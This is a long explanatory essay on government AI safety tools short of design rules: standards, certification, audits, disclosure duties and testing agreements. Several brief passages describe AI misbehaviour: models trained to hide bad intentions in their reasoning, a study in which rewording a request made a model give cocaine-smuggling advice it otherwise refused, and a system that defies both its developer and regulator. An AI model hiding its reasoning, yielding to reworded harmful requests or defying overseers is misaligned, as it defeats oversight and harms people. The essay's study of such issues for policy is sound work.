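# Government roles in AI safety short of regulating designs: standards, certification and working with developers

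## What can a government do about AI safety without regulating designs?

AI safety policy covers what governments do to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Much of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, which a small number of companies build. A government could pass a law on how companies must build these models. It could instead set a limit on results without dictating the design, or require companies to plan for danger and publish what they know. It can also do a lot without imposing any duty. It can help industry write standards, test models with the developer's consent, or spend public money only on products that meet a standard.

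Most of these options are older than AI. Regulators developed them for chemicals, food and cars, and car brakes are one of the clearest examples of how the options differ.

### Four kinds of rule, and a car's brakes

A design rule is a legal requirement on how a firm builds its product. It can require or forbid a part or method. US law has several for brakes, set out in *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For example, the driver must work the main brakes with a foot control, and a car with antilock brakes may not have a switch that turns them off.

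A performance rule requires a measurable result and leaves the method to the maker. The same document has those too. For example, a car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, and its engineers mostly decide how. The test conditions take up far more room than the limit. The car must meet the limit at least once in six attempts, on a road with a specified grip and with no more than 500 newtons of force on the pedal. For a car too slow to reach 100 km/h, the limit comes from the formula S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the test speed in km/h and S is the stopping distance in metres, which gives 46.4 metres at 80 km/h.

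Under a management-based rule, a firm must assess its own risks, write a plan to control them, and follow the plan. In the brake example, a regulator would tell each carmaker to work out how its brakes could fail, write down what it will do about each failure, and keep records to prove that it did so. This part of the example is invented, but such rules are common in other industries. *Rule Design* (Coglianese 2024) describes how large US chemical plants must analyse their own hazards, choose measures to reduce them, write operating and emergency procedures, and audit themselves. Food processors and offshore drillers work under similar rules.

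A government can require companies to publish information without regulating their designs or even their planning. American car buyers can read a new car's crash rating on a window sticker, and a 2015 law directed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require crash-avoidance information beside it. A car with a poor rating is still legal to sell, but its maker must show buyers the rating.

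Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, classifies rules by whether they set the means or the end, and whether they target one link in the chain that leads to an accident or the accident itself. Design rules set the means for one link. Performance rules set the end for one link. A limit on stopping distance, for example, addresses only one cause of crashes. Management-based rules set broader means (analyse, plan, follow the plan) and direct managers to the whole problem. The fourth category is the general duty to avoid disasters by any route or pay when one happens. Liability law works this way, and regulators mostly keep the general duty as a backstop. Coglianese has no separate category for duties to publish.

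These rules make different demands on the regulator. Design rules are easy to check, since an inspector can see at a glance whether a pedal is there. They work well where a risk is well understood and similar across firms, but they give firms little reason to look for anything better. Performance rules only work if somebody can measure the result; otherwise firms comply with the wording of the limit without achieving its purpose. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) concluded from case studies in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that requiring firms to plan can be effective where firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure. However, a firm can fill in the forms and change nothing, and it takes a skilled inspector to notice.

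The categories are not always distinct. In a 1988 passage quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research centre, a US court said that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule requiring cars to have lights.

Still, the distinction between design and performance rules has practical consequences for the brake standard. In June 2026 NHTSA began the process of dropping the pedal requirement, a design rule written for human drivers, for cars that only software will ever drive. The stopping distances would stay for all the vehicles that the standard covers. The performance rule also needs some changes, because its test procedure specifies the force on a pedal, but the 70-metre limit can apply whether a person or software is driving.

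### The same rules for AI

A design rule for AI might ban a training method. For example, some safety researchers worry that penalizing a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning will teach it to hide them, and a legislature could forbid developers to train models that way. Experts sharply disagree about whether it should.

A performance rule might set a ceiling on a dangerous-capability test, barring companies from releasing any model that, with its safeguards on, gives a novice more than a set amount of help towards a biological weapon. Compliance would be hard to measure because testers have no agreed way to score a model's danger, whereas there is agreement on what a metre is and how to run a braking test. The blurring that the court noticed could also occur here, because if only one known training technique kept models under the ceiling, the rule would in effect require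 that technique.

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest AI developers to write and publish a safety framework, a document on how the company will find and control catastrophic risks. Illinois goes furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

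Another law firm's guide, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), lists what the framework must contain. The company must define thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply measures to reduce the risk, and review both before it releases a model or makes significant use of one internally. It must also protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models against theft, and have a way to spot and handle serious incidents. The company sets the thresholds itself, but it must publish its framework and follow it.

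The Illinois Act also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model, including the results and the part that outside evaluators played. Many developers already publish a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, and this can satisfy much of the requirement. The publishing duty does not by itself stop a company from releasing a model with alarming results, but it lets outsiders read about them and draw their own conclusions.

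### Tools short of a legal duty

A few bodies do most of the AI safety work that stops short of regulating designs. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's measurement and standards agency. It dates from 1901, and its work ranges from official time to data encryption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. ISO and IEC are international standards organisations that publish joint standards on information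 technology, including AI, under the label ISO/IEC. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and the European Commission has asked them for standards to support the EU's AI Act.

A standard is an agreed written specification for a product or a process. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), which favours governing AI through standards over statutes, distinguishes technical standards from management standards. A technical standard might specify how two components connect or how to run a safety test. A management standard covers how an organisation runs itself, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. Committees of companies and other interested parties negotiate most standards by consensus, and firms adopt them because customers or suppliers expect it. Governments can help by lending experts and doing the measurement research. CAISI's remit includes this work,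 and in February 2026 it launched a programme on standards for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*).

To test models by agreement, a government needs only a willing developer. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff examine models before their public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide a version with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities.

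Governments can also get voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

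A government can also decline to buy from firms that fall short of a standard. Those firms would lose a large customer, and the government would need no new law on AI development. The arrangements for this are at an early stage in the United States, where CAISI has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI when agencies buy it.

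The table runs roughly from the least pressure on a firm to the most.

| Tool | Who writes the requirement? | Who checks? | What happens to a firm that refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting public promises | Government and firms together | The firm, plus any auditor it hires | Bad publicity |
| Testing by agreement | Government and the developer, in a negotiated agreement | Government testers | Nothing in law; it forgoes the testers' findings |
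| Helping to write standards | A standards body, with government experts in the room | The firm, its customers, or nobody | Nothing in law; some customers may go elsewhere |
| Recognising certifiers | Usually a standards body | A private certifier | It gets no certificate, and may lose buyers who want one |
| Buying only to a standard | The purchasing agency, often by citing a standard | The agency, or a certifier it trusts | It loses the government's business |

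### From standard to certificate

A government that recognises certifiers is several steps away from the product. Suppose a standards body publishes a specification for brake pads. Checking whether a pad meets it is called conformity assessment. The maker can test its own pads and declare that they pass, or a carmaker can test a batch before buying. An independent laboratory can also test the pads and, if they pass, issue a certificate, which is a written statement that they meet the standard. Buyers may not know whether the laboratory is competent, so an accreditation body can examine it and officially recognise its competence. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this in Britain, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board does it in the United States.

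The same chain can work for AI, where a certifier might examine a model, a product that contains one, or a company's risk management. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of a group of academics, auditors and companies, found many of the pieces in place but named several gaps. One was a lack of demand for certificates. Certifiers spend heavily on methods and training before they can sell anything, and they hold back unless they expect customers, so the group wanted governments and other big buyers to start asking for certificates. Another gap was that nobody had settled which company an auditor should hold responsible when one trains a model, another runs it on its servers and a third builds the product that people use.

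The group's deeper complaint was that early AI standards dealt with how companies make and carry out decisions, but not with whether those decisions should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. The group thought elected governments, not standards committees, had to settle that first. This seems right, and it limits how much a government can delegate. It can leave the specification to engineers and the checking to private firms, but if it has not decided what counts as safe enough, a certificate will reflect whatever the committee or the customer cared about.

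### Binding rules that prescribe no design

Whether a requirement is voluntary is separate from whether it regulates design. It is voluntary if firms may refuse it, and it regulates design if it fixes the method. The specification for HTTP/2, which governs how browsers and web servers exchange data, is close to pure design, but firms adopt it by choice. The requirement that cars have a foot brake also regulates design, but it is compulsory.

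The outside audit is the clearest case in AI, because it now exists as both a voluntary promise and a legal duty. Under the White House accord, companies promise to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. Under the Illinois Act, they must hire one every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever applies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must send it to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version. Neither the accord nor the Act sets rules for how to train a model. As NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the Illinois auditors will check, among other things, whether a company has kept to its own published framework. A company with an undemanding framework may therefore find the audit fairly easy to pass. Companies evidently do not regard the duty as trivial,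 though, since a similar requirement that New York's legislature first passed was dropped from the law after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues for compulsory registration of frontier models. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data went into a model, what tests they ran, and what they know of its abilities and risks, but they would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do when they fail to check that a worker may legally work in the country. If a serious danger came to light, the government could suspend a model's registration, taking it off the market without having set any rules on how to build it.

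## Why do many experts oppose rules on how AI is designed, and who disagrees?

Hadfield's proposed registration scheme would bind every frontier developer without regulating how models are designed. Many people who oppose design rules would welcome a binding duty of that kind, while others oppose design rules because they oppose any new duties. The two groups use many of the same arguments, so it is easy to mistake a supporter of compulsory audits for an opponent of AI regulation.

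### Three positions

People who want no new binding duties usually favour "soft law", meaning published expectations that a government does not directly enforce, such as codes of conduct. Thierer (2023) argues for this approach in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He proposes that agencies such as NIST bring companies and other interested parties together to agree on best practices, and that consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts deal with companies whose safety claims turn out to be false. Thierer concedes that some advance restrictions on AI may eventually become necessary, but wants governments to try their existing powers first. The British government took a similar approach in March 2023, when it left AI to existing regulators and saw no need yet for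 a new law.

Coglianese, who classifies rules by means and ends, wants binding duties but few design rules. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based rules, with regulators or auditors checking that firms follow their plans. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would have governments set the outcomes and make developers buy oversight from licensed private regulators. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends requiring industry to publish information about its systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, only partly fits this group, because the legislation he proposed in November 2026 combines compulsory risk assessments and outside testing with a government power to block risky training.

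Some people would go further and legally require developers to obtain a licence or meet technical requirements. In 2016 Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In a mid-2024 survey of 29 European experts on AI policy, some also wanted high regulatory standards like the FDA's (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025, *Governing rapid technological change*). China's government already sets numerical requirements for chatbots. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright and regulates the statistical properties of the data behind some high-risk systems, but most of its duties concern how companies manage risk.

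An expert can consistently oppose design rules and support licensing, because a licence can depend on how a product performs rather than how it is designed. The FDA judges a drug mostly on trial results and does not tell chemists which molecule to make. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to license a model because it did badly in tests, without taking a view on how the developer trained it. But the FDA can work this way because medicine has agreed methods for running trials. Without agreed tests, an AI regulator would probably end up asking how the developer built the model, and its licence conditions could become design rules in practice.

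### Do regulators know enough, and can they keep up?

Much of Coglianese and Crum's argument is that writing a good prescriptive rule requires knowing in advance which actions or results to mandate, and developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do. In one of their examples, a legislator might propose banning race as an input to a model to prevent discrimination. The model can still discriminate through postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban could make it harder for the developer to find and fix the problem.

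This is a good argument against that rule, but it counts against management-based rules too. A regulator who doesn't understand training well enough to write rules about it may not be able to tell whether a company's risk plan is any good. The case for management-based rules assumes that regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at setting detailed rules, an assumption Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) state openly in *From Principles to Rules*. It seems plausible, since finding a flaw in someone else's plan is usually easier than writing the plan. Regulators can also learn. CAISI and UK AISI now test frontier models themselves, so the American and British governments know more about these systems than they did when Thierer wrote in 2023.

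Thierer relies more on the argument that technology changes faster than governments can regulate it, which scholars of technology law call the "pacing problem". Products change in months, while an agency can take years to write a rule, so a rule about a particular product may be out of date before it takes effect. The history of the EU's AI Act supports this. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The final law has separate provisions for general-purpose models because the original scheme, which sorted AI systems by their uses, did not suit them well. In the first round of the survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 81% of the experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the following ten years.

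Governments vary in how quickly they can act, though. Hadfield and Clark describe how China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and its standards body had turned them into specific tests by 2024. The EU can update parts of the AI Act without passing a new law, and 78% of second-round respondents in the European survey considered this important for keeping the Act current. One respondent disputed the premise of the speed argument, saying that regulation sets out what a society expects and new technologies have to fit those expectations. The speed argument seems strongest against writing a technical method into a statute, weaker against putting the method in an annex that officials can revise in a few months, and hardly relevant to a general duty such as hiring an auditor.

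### No agreed safe design

Even a fast and well-informed regulator would have trouble writing a design rule for frontier models, because nobody has yet shown that any particular design is safe. Hadfield and Clark call the lack of detailed requirements for AI a "technical deficit" and contrast it with the rules for older products. Under Canada's toy rules, a doll's fabric fails if a sample held at 45 degrees ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Makers of aviation software can follow a detailed industry standard, DO-178C, to show that they comply with US safety rules. Governments have told AI developers that their systems should be "fair" or "robust", but have not settled how to measure either quality. Fairness has several statistical definitions, and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once.

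Hadfield and Clark do not conclude that governments should stay out of technical matters. They think current laws are too vague to control AI, including management-based laws, which leave companies to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Coglianese and Crum see that flexibility as the main advantage of such laws. Both pairs oppose old-fashioned prescriptive regulation, but they disagree about whether its absence has left a gap.

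China is a counterexample to the claim that governments can't write technical requirements for AI. Its 2024 standard requires developers of generative AI services to build a library of at least 10,000 keywords and two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first bank and at most 5% of the second. The keyword library is close to a design rule, and the refusal rates are a performance rule. According to Hadfield and Clark, nobody yet knows how the standard has affected the quality and cost of Chinese models. The law behind it also requires services to uphold "core socialist values", so a high refusal rate partly measures political compliance. Still, the example shows that a government can produce technical requirements quickly if it is willing to set numerical thresholds.

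Some narrow design rules may already be reasonable. Coglianese and Crum accept that a law could require developers to program chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with crisis helpline information. Schuett and colleagues also think that some requirements on frontier developers could be specific rules from the start. A legislature can ban a training method knowing only that it does harm, but to require one it has to know that the method works and that nothing better is about to replace it. Even a ban can be hard to justify, as the dispute about penalizing models for their written reasoning shows.

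### Can a test score stand in for safety?

If design rules are premature, the natural alternative is a performance rule, which needs a measurement that predicts how a model will behave after release. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI has no such measurement. It compares AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with car crash tests. Engineers understand the causes of crash damage well enough to know that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h will withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody understands AI models well enough to know which changes in a user's request will alter the response.

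To test this, Stanovsky and colleagues used AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests, based on government regulations and company policies, that models should refuse. They took 160 of these requests and wrote 20 versions of each, changing the surrounding instructions and formatting but keeping the content. They gave every version to 11 models and had another AI model judge the 35,200 responses. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20. Qwen2-7B gave advice on smuggling cocaine under one wording and refused under another.

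The experiment used fairly small models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and much larger models with extra filters might be steadier. Some of the variation was probably chance: for the typical model, only about a quarter of the pairs of wordings differed by a statistically significant amount. A regulator could also allow for wording by testing many versions and counting the worst score, but without a theory of what drives the model's behaviour, nobody can say how many versions are enough. The results still look bad for a rule like China's, because a 95% refusal rate leaves a margin of five points, and the scores of most models that Stanovsky and colleagues tested changed by at least that much when only the wording changed.

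### Would it be better to regulate uses?

Another objection to design rules is that one model can have many uses. Coglianese and Crum point out that a rule has to generalize, which works if the products are similar and cause similar problems for reasons people understand. AI systems recommend films, detect tumours, steer cars and write software. A general-purpose model can do many such jobs, and its developer doesn't know which ones customers will choose. The harms vary as much as the uses, so Coglianese and Crum reject uniform performance tests for general-purpose models as well as uniform design standards. They make an exception for narrow products, such as an AI system that brakes a car, which can take the same test as any other brakes.

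This leads some people to propose regulating uses rather than models. Stanovsky and colleagues would sort applications into two tiers. In high-risk areas such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and legal decisions, the law would require human oversight, and auditors would examine what the system did in real use. In low-risk areas such as summarizing text, the law would require only warnings and disclaimers. Officials could assign an application to a tier without knowing how the model works.

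This scheme is sensible for hospitals and courts, though requiring a human in the loop does fix part of an application's design. It is poorly suited to the dangers that most concern frontier AI policy. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon could ask a general chatbot, which would fall in the low-risk tier because it is not a medical or legal system. A developer can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally. To deal with such cases, a government probably has to put some duties on the developer of the model.

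### Would rules protect large firms or drive developers away?

Opponents of regulation often argue that it protects large firms. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a large company can spread it over more revenue than a small one. A design rule could add to this advantage if it required the method the leading company already used. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture". Many Americans share this suspicion. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults, 43% thought the AI industry's proposals for its own regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

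The strength of this argument against a rule depends on who has to comply. The heaviest duties in the Illinois Act fall only on the largest developers, so they cost a start-up nothing, whereas a licence for every developer would be a much bigger barrier. Voluntary standards have the same problem. Large companies can afford to pay people to work on standards committees full-time, as Hadfield and Clark note, but small businesses and public interest groups mostly can't. The argument is a reason to exempt small firms and to be wary of rules that large firms write, binding or not.

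The last common objection is that developers will leave. Thierer uses the term "innovation arbitrage" for this, meaning that if one government clamps down, others will welcome the companies and their products. This is a serious worry for a government with a small market, but one with a large market can apply its rules to any product sold there, wherever the developer is based. The EU's AI Act covers any AI system that a company puts on the EU market, so a developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would escape the Act only by giving up its European customers. It might do that, or release its models later in Europe, and Europeans would then lose some of the benefits of AI.

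In a survey by Ojanen and colleagues, only 19% of experts thought the EU's approach was likely to hinder innovation and push companies, investors and skilled workers to other parts of the world, while 46% thought this unlikely. But only two of the 22 experts who answered that round of the survey worked in industry, so the sample included few of the people who would decide whether to move. A related worry is that Western rules would hand the lead to China, but China regulates AI too, and in some areas its requirements are more specific than Western ones.

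### Can a duty to plan do better?

Most of these arguments don't rule out management-based rules, and Coglianese and Crum describe what one might look like for AI. A firm would have to document what its system is for and identify how it could fail or cause harm. It might also have to test the system by trying to make it misbehave, and set up channels for reporting harms after release. Regulators could inspect the documents and the training data, and outside auditors could review the plan.

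One example from Coglianese and Crum is a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, in which a self-driving test car hit a woman crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that a regulator or auditor who reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is easy to say in hindsight, but a reviewer could make that request without knowing how to design the software.

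Coglianese and Crum cite some evidence from other industries. One study found lower toxic air pollution in US states that made firms plan to prevent it, and another found less foodborne illness after the government required food safety plans. Officials could tell whether these plans were working by measuring the pollution or counting the illnesses. It would be much harder to tell whether plans to prevent an AI catastrophe were working, because a company with a poor plan may go for years without a catastrophe.

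Management-based rules also depend on firms' honesty. Coglianese and Crum distinguish between a firm with malevolent goals, a well-meaning firm that gives its AI system the wrong objective, and a system that defies both the firm and the regulator. A duty to plan works best for the well-meaning firm, which may discover its mistake while planning. A malevolent firm can write an excellent plan and ignore it. When a system defies its developer, the plan helps only if the developer can detect the defiance. For systems with a bad record, Coglianese and Crum would consider requiring firms to get a regulator's approval for their plans, which is close to requiring a licence.

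Schuett and colleagues propose that governments first require developers to follow broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers complied, while the government urgently built up its own expertise. The requirements would then probably become more specific, for example by making developers test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles and tell developers exactly what the law expects, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

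Schuett and colleagues list the seven assumptions behind this proposal so that readers can dispute them. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public's. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, that regulators are better at assessing practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules. Some of the assumptions should become less true as governments test more models and safety practices mature, so on this view the case against detailed technical rules depends partly on timing.

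### What have experts and the public said?

Researchers have mostly asked experts about safety practices, not about kinds of rule. In April and May 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of these experts, 98% agreed that the companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 98% agreed that they should have third parties audit their models.

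These results are mainly of historical interest, since the experts answered before the AI Act passed and before the US and British governments had set up their testing institutes. The researchers asked what companies should do, not what the law should require, and someone can think a company should hire an auditor without wanting the law to require it. The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had increased agreement. Notifying a government body before deploying a model was among the five least popular practices, though more experts supported it than opposed it.

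Later surveys have asked more about policy, with conflicting results. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study for the research organization RAND, in which 24 US experts assessed 11 types of measure over three rounds in early 2025. The experts saw most promise in voluntary safety standards and in incentives to find and disclose risks, and least in stricter measures such as mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards, but they weren't very optimistic about any of the measures. Their ratings reflected what they thought was feasible as well as desirable, and they doubted that the federal government would pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years. About 18 months later, Illinois enacted mandatory audits. Experts who rated audits low on feasibility might now reconsider, although the law doesn't show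 that audits will work.

European experts were much less keen on voluntary measures. In the second round of the survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 80% of about 20 respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on "industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. The term "self-regulation" may have put some of them off, since 55% of the same group thought that developing standards with industry was important for keeping the AI Act up to date. They seem to have objected to relying on these tools alone. The experts who contributed to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly thought that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement.

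In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Hung, Trager, Perset and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to respond to 98 statements about the thresholds at which a developer should have to do more to assess or reduce risk. A government needs to decide when a duty applies, whichever kind of rule it chooses.

The American public favours strong measures. In a June 2026 Verasight poll, 89% of adults supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before deployment. Four in five would let the federal government block the release of a system it found to pose a risk. The exact percentages probably shouldn't carry much weight, because the questions did not mention any drawbacks, and 56% of respondents said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether the government or an AI company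 was the better judge of a model's safety. All three measures could apply without any rule on how to build a model, although the power to block a release resembles licensing.

None of these surveys included a question on whether the law should prescribe how companies design or train their models. The RAND study came closest with its question about mandatory safety standards, but a standard can set a result or a process instead of a design. The claim that many experts oppose design rules therefore depends on other evidence. Scholars of regulation such as Coglianese and Hadfield have argued against prescriptive rules in print, and almost all Western governments that have acted on AI have chosen management-based approaches, according to Hadfield and Clark's review of the field. This evidence reasonably supports the claim, though nobody has counted how many experts agree. There is less evidence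 that experts want to leave safety to voluntary action. Most of the European panel rejected that idea, and the American panel rated voluntary standards highly but expected only modest results from them.

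## How are AI safety standards written, and what do they ask of developers?

Most of the AI standards and guidance that governments rely on come from NIST in the United States, the international bodies ISO and IEC, or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. NIST decides for itself what to publish, while national standards bodies vote on ISO and IEC standards. CEN and CENELEC also vote on their standards, but when they write standards for an EU law, the European Commission orders the work and decides whether the result has legal effect.

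### NIST consults, then decides

Congress asked NIST for an AI Risk Management Framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST asked the public for information that July, followed with a concept paper, released two full drafts in 2022, and published the framework in 2023. More than 240 organisations, including companies, universities and campaign groups, sent comments, but none had a vote. NIST's staff wrote the text and settled the disagreements.

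The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a company is building a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the chatbot's risks and who can stop a release. Under "map", it writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, such as a wrong dose for a child. Under "measure", it tests how often these errors happen. Under "manage", it decides how to respond to the results, for example by fixing the chatbot or dropping it.

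The framework divides these functions into 72 more specific outcomes. One of them, Measure 2.6, is that the company has shown that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the company's risk tolerance. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the company decides for itself whether to accept one wrong dose in ten thousand answers or one in a hundred.

Companies use the framework voluntarily, and NIST doesn't check whether they follow it. Because it is a government document, a new government can change it. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

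NIST wants companies to take the lead in writing standards for AI agents. The programme it launched in February 2026 supports that work and adds government research on the security and identity of agents. An agent that books a flight, for example, may have to prove to the airline's website whom it works for and how much it is allowed to spend. If every website uses its own method, agents will be less useful and easier to impersonate.

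NIST also does measurement work that later standards may need. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST launched in July 2026 to grade models' performance in selected areas using exclusive data. Because developers haven't seen the test questions, they can't train their models on them, so the scores should be more trustworthy than those from public benchmarks. NIST has run similar tests of face recognition software since 2000.

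### Why US agencies start with private standards

In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private consensus bodies rather than write their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The law was partly meant to save the cost of specifications that only the government used.

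OMB's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, sets out how agencies should apply the law. A standards body qualifies if it is open to interested parties, balances their interests, follows due process, hears appeals and decides by consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Agencies should send staff to the committees that matter to their work. These staff can vote like other members but should not dominate.

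If a federal agency wants its AI suppliers to meet a security standard, it should look for a suitable private one before drafting its own. It can reject a weak standard, because the Circular counts a standard as impractical if it is inadequate for the agency's purposes. But the agency then has to write something better, and few agencies have the staff to do that for AI.

### At ISO and IEC, countries vote

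ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. Some of these are private, such as the American National Standards Institute, and some are government agencies, as in China. Each national body picks its own experts, many of whom work for technology companies that pay for their time. A standard usually goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes the standard, and the committee votes on whether to start. Enough members must also promise to supply experts.
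2. A working group writes a draft and revises it in response to the committee's comments, until no significant objection remains.
3. All the national members have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against.
4. If the draft needs technical changes, the members vote again on a final version. This takes eight weeks, and they can only accept or reject it.

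Developing an international standard takes about three years. Each country has one vote, regardless of size. Governments can send officials in their national delegations, but no government can order or veto a standard. The result still matters to them because World Trade Organization rules require countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

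SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and organisations can be certified to it.

### CEN and CENELEC write to order

Since 1985 the EU has mostly kept technical detail out of its product laws. These laws state the essential requirements, and European standards bodies work out how a company can meet them. The Commission sends these bodies a formal request, reviews what they produce, and cites an acceptable standard in the EU's Official Journal. The result is called a harmonised standard.

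The AI Act relies on this method for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the standards. National standards bodies choose its experts. Seven European Commission officials also take part as observers, according to a Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They explain the law and comment on drafts but don't vote or write the text.

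EU law also gives a role in standard-setting to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions. The EU helps fund their work on standards of all kinds. The consumer body, for example, gets about €1.37 million a year. The small-business body leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management.

JTC 21 has completed one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements, with guidance, for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. The standard took legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert (2026) record the last few steps.

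| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI |
| February 2025 | Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems |
| June 2025 | The Commission updated its request to match the final AI Act |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC issued a full draft of EN 18286 for comment |
| June 2026 | The formal vote closed |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard |
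| October 2026 | The Commission cited it in the Official Journal |

Members of the public can comment on a draft through their national standards body. In Germany, DIN (2026) accepted comments on the German version until 20 April 2026 and sold copies of the draft from €149.80.

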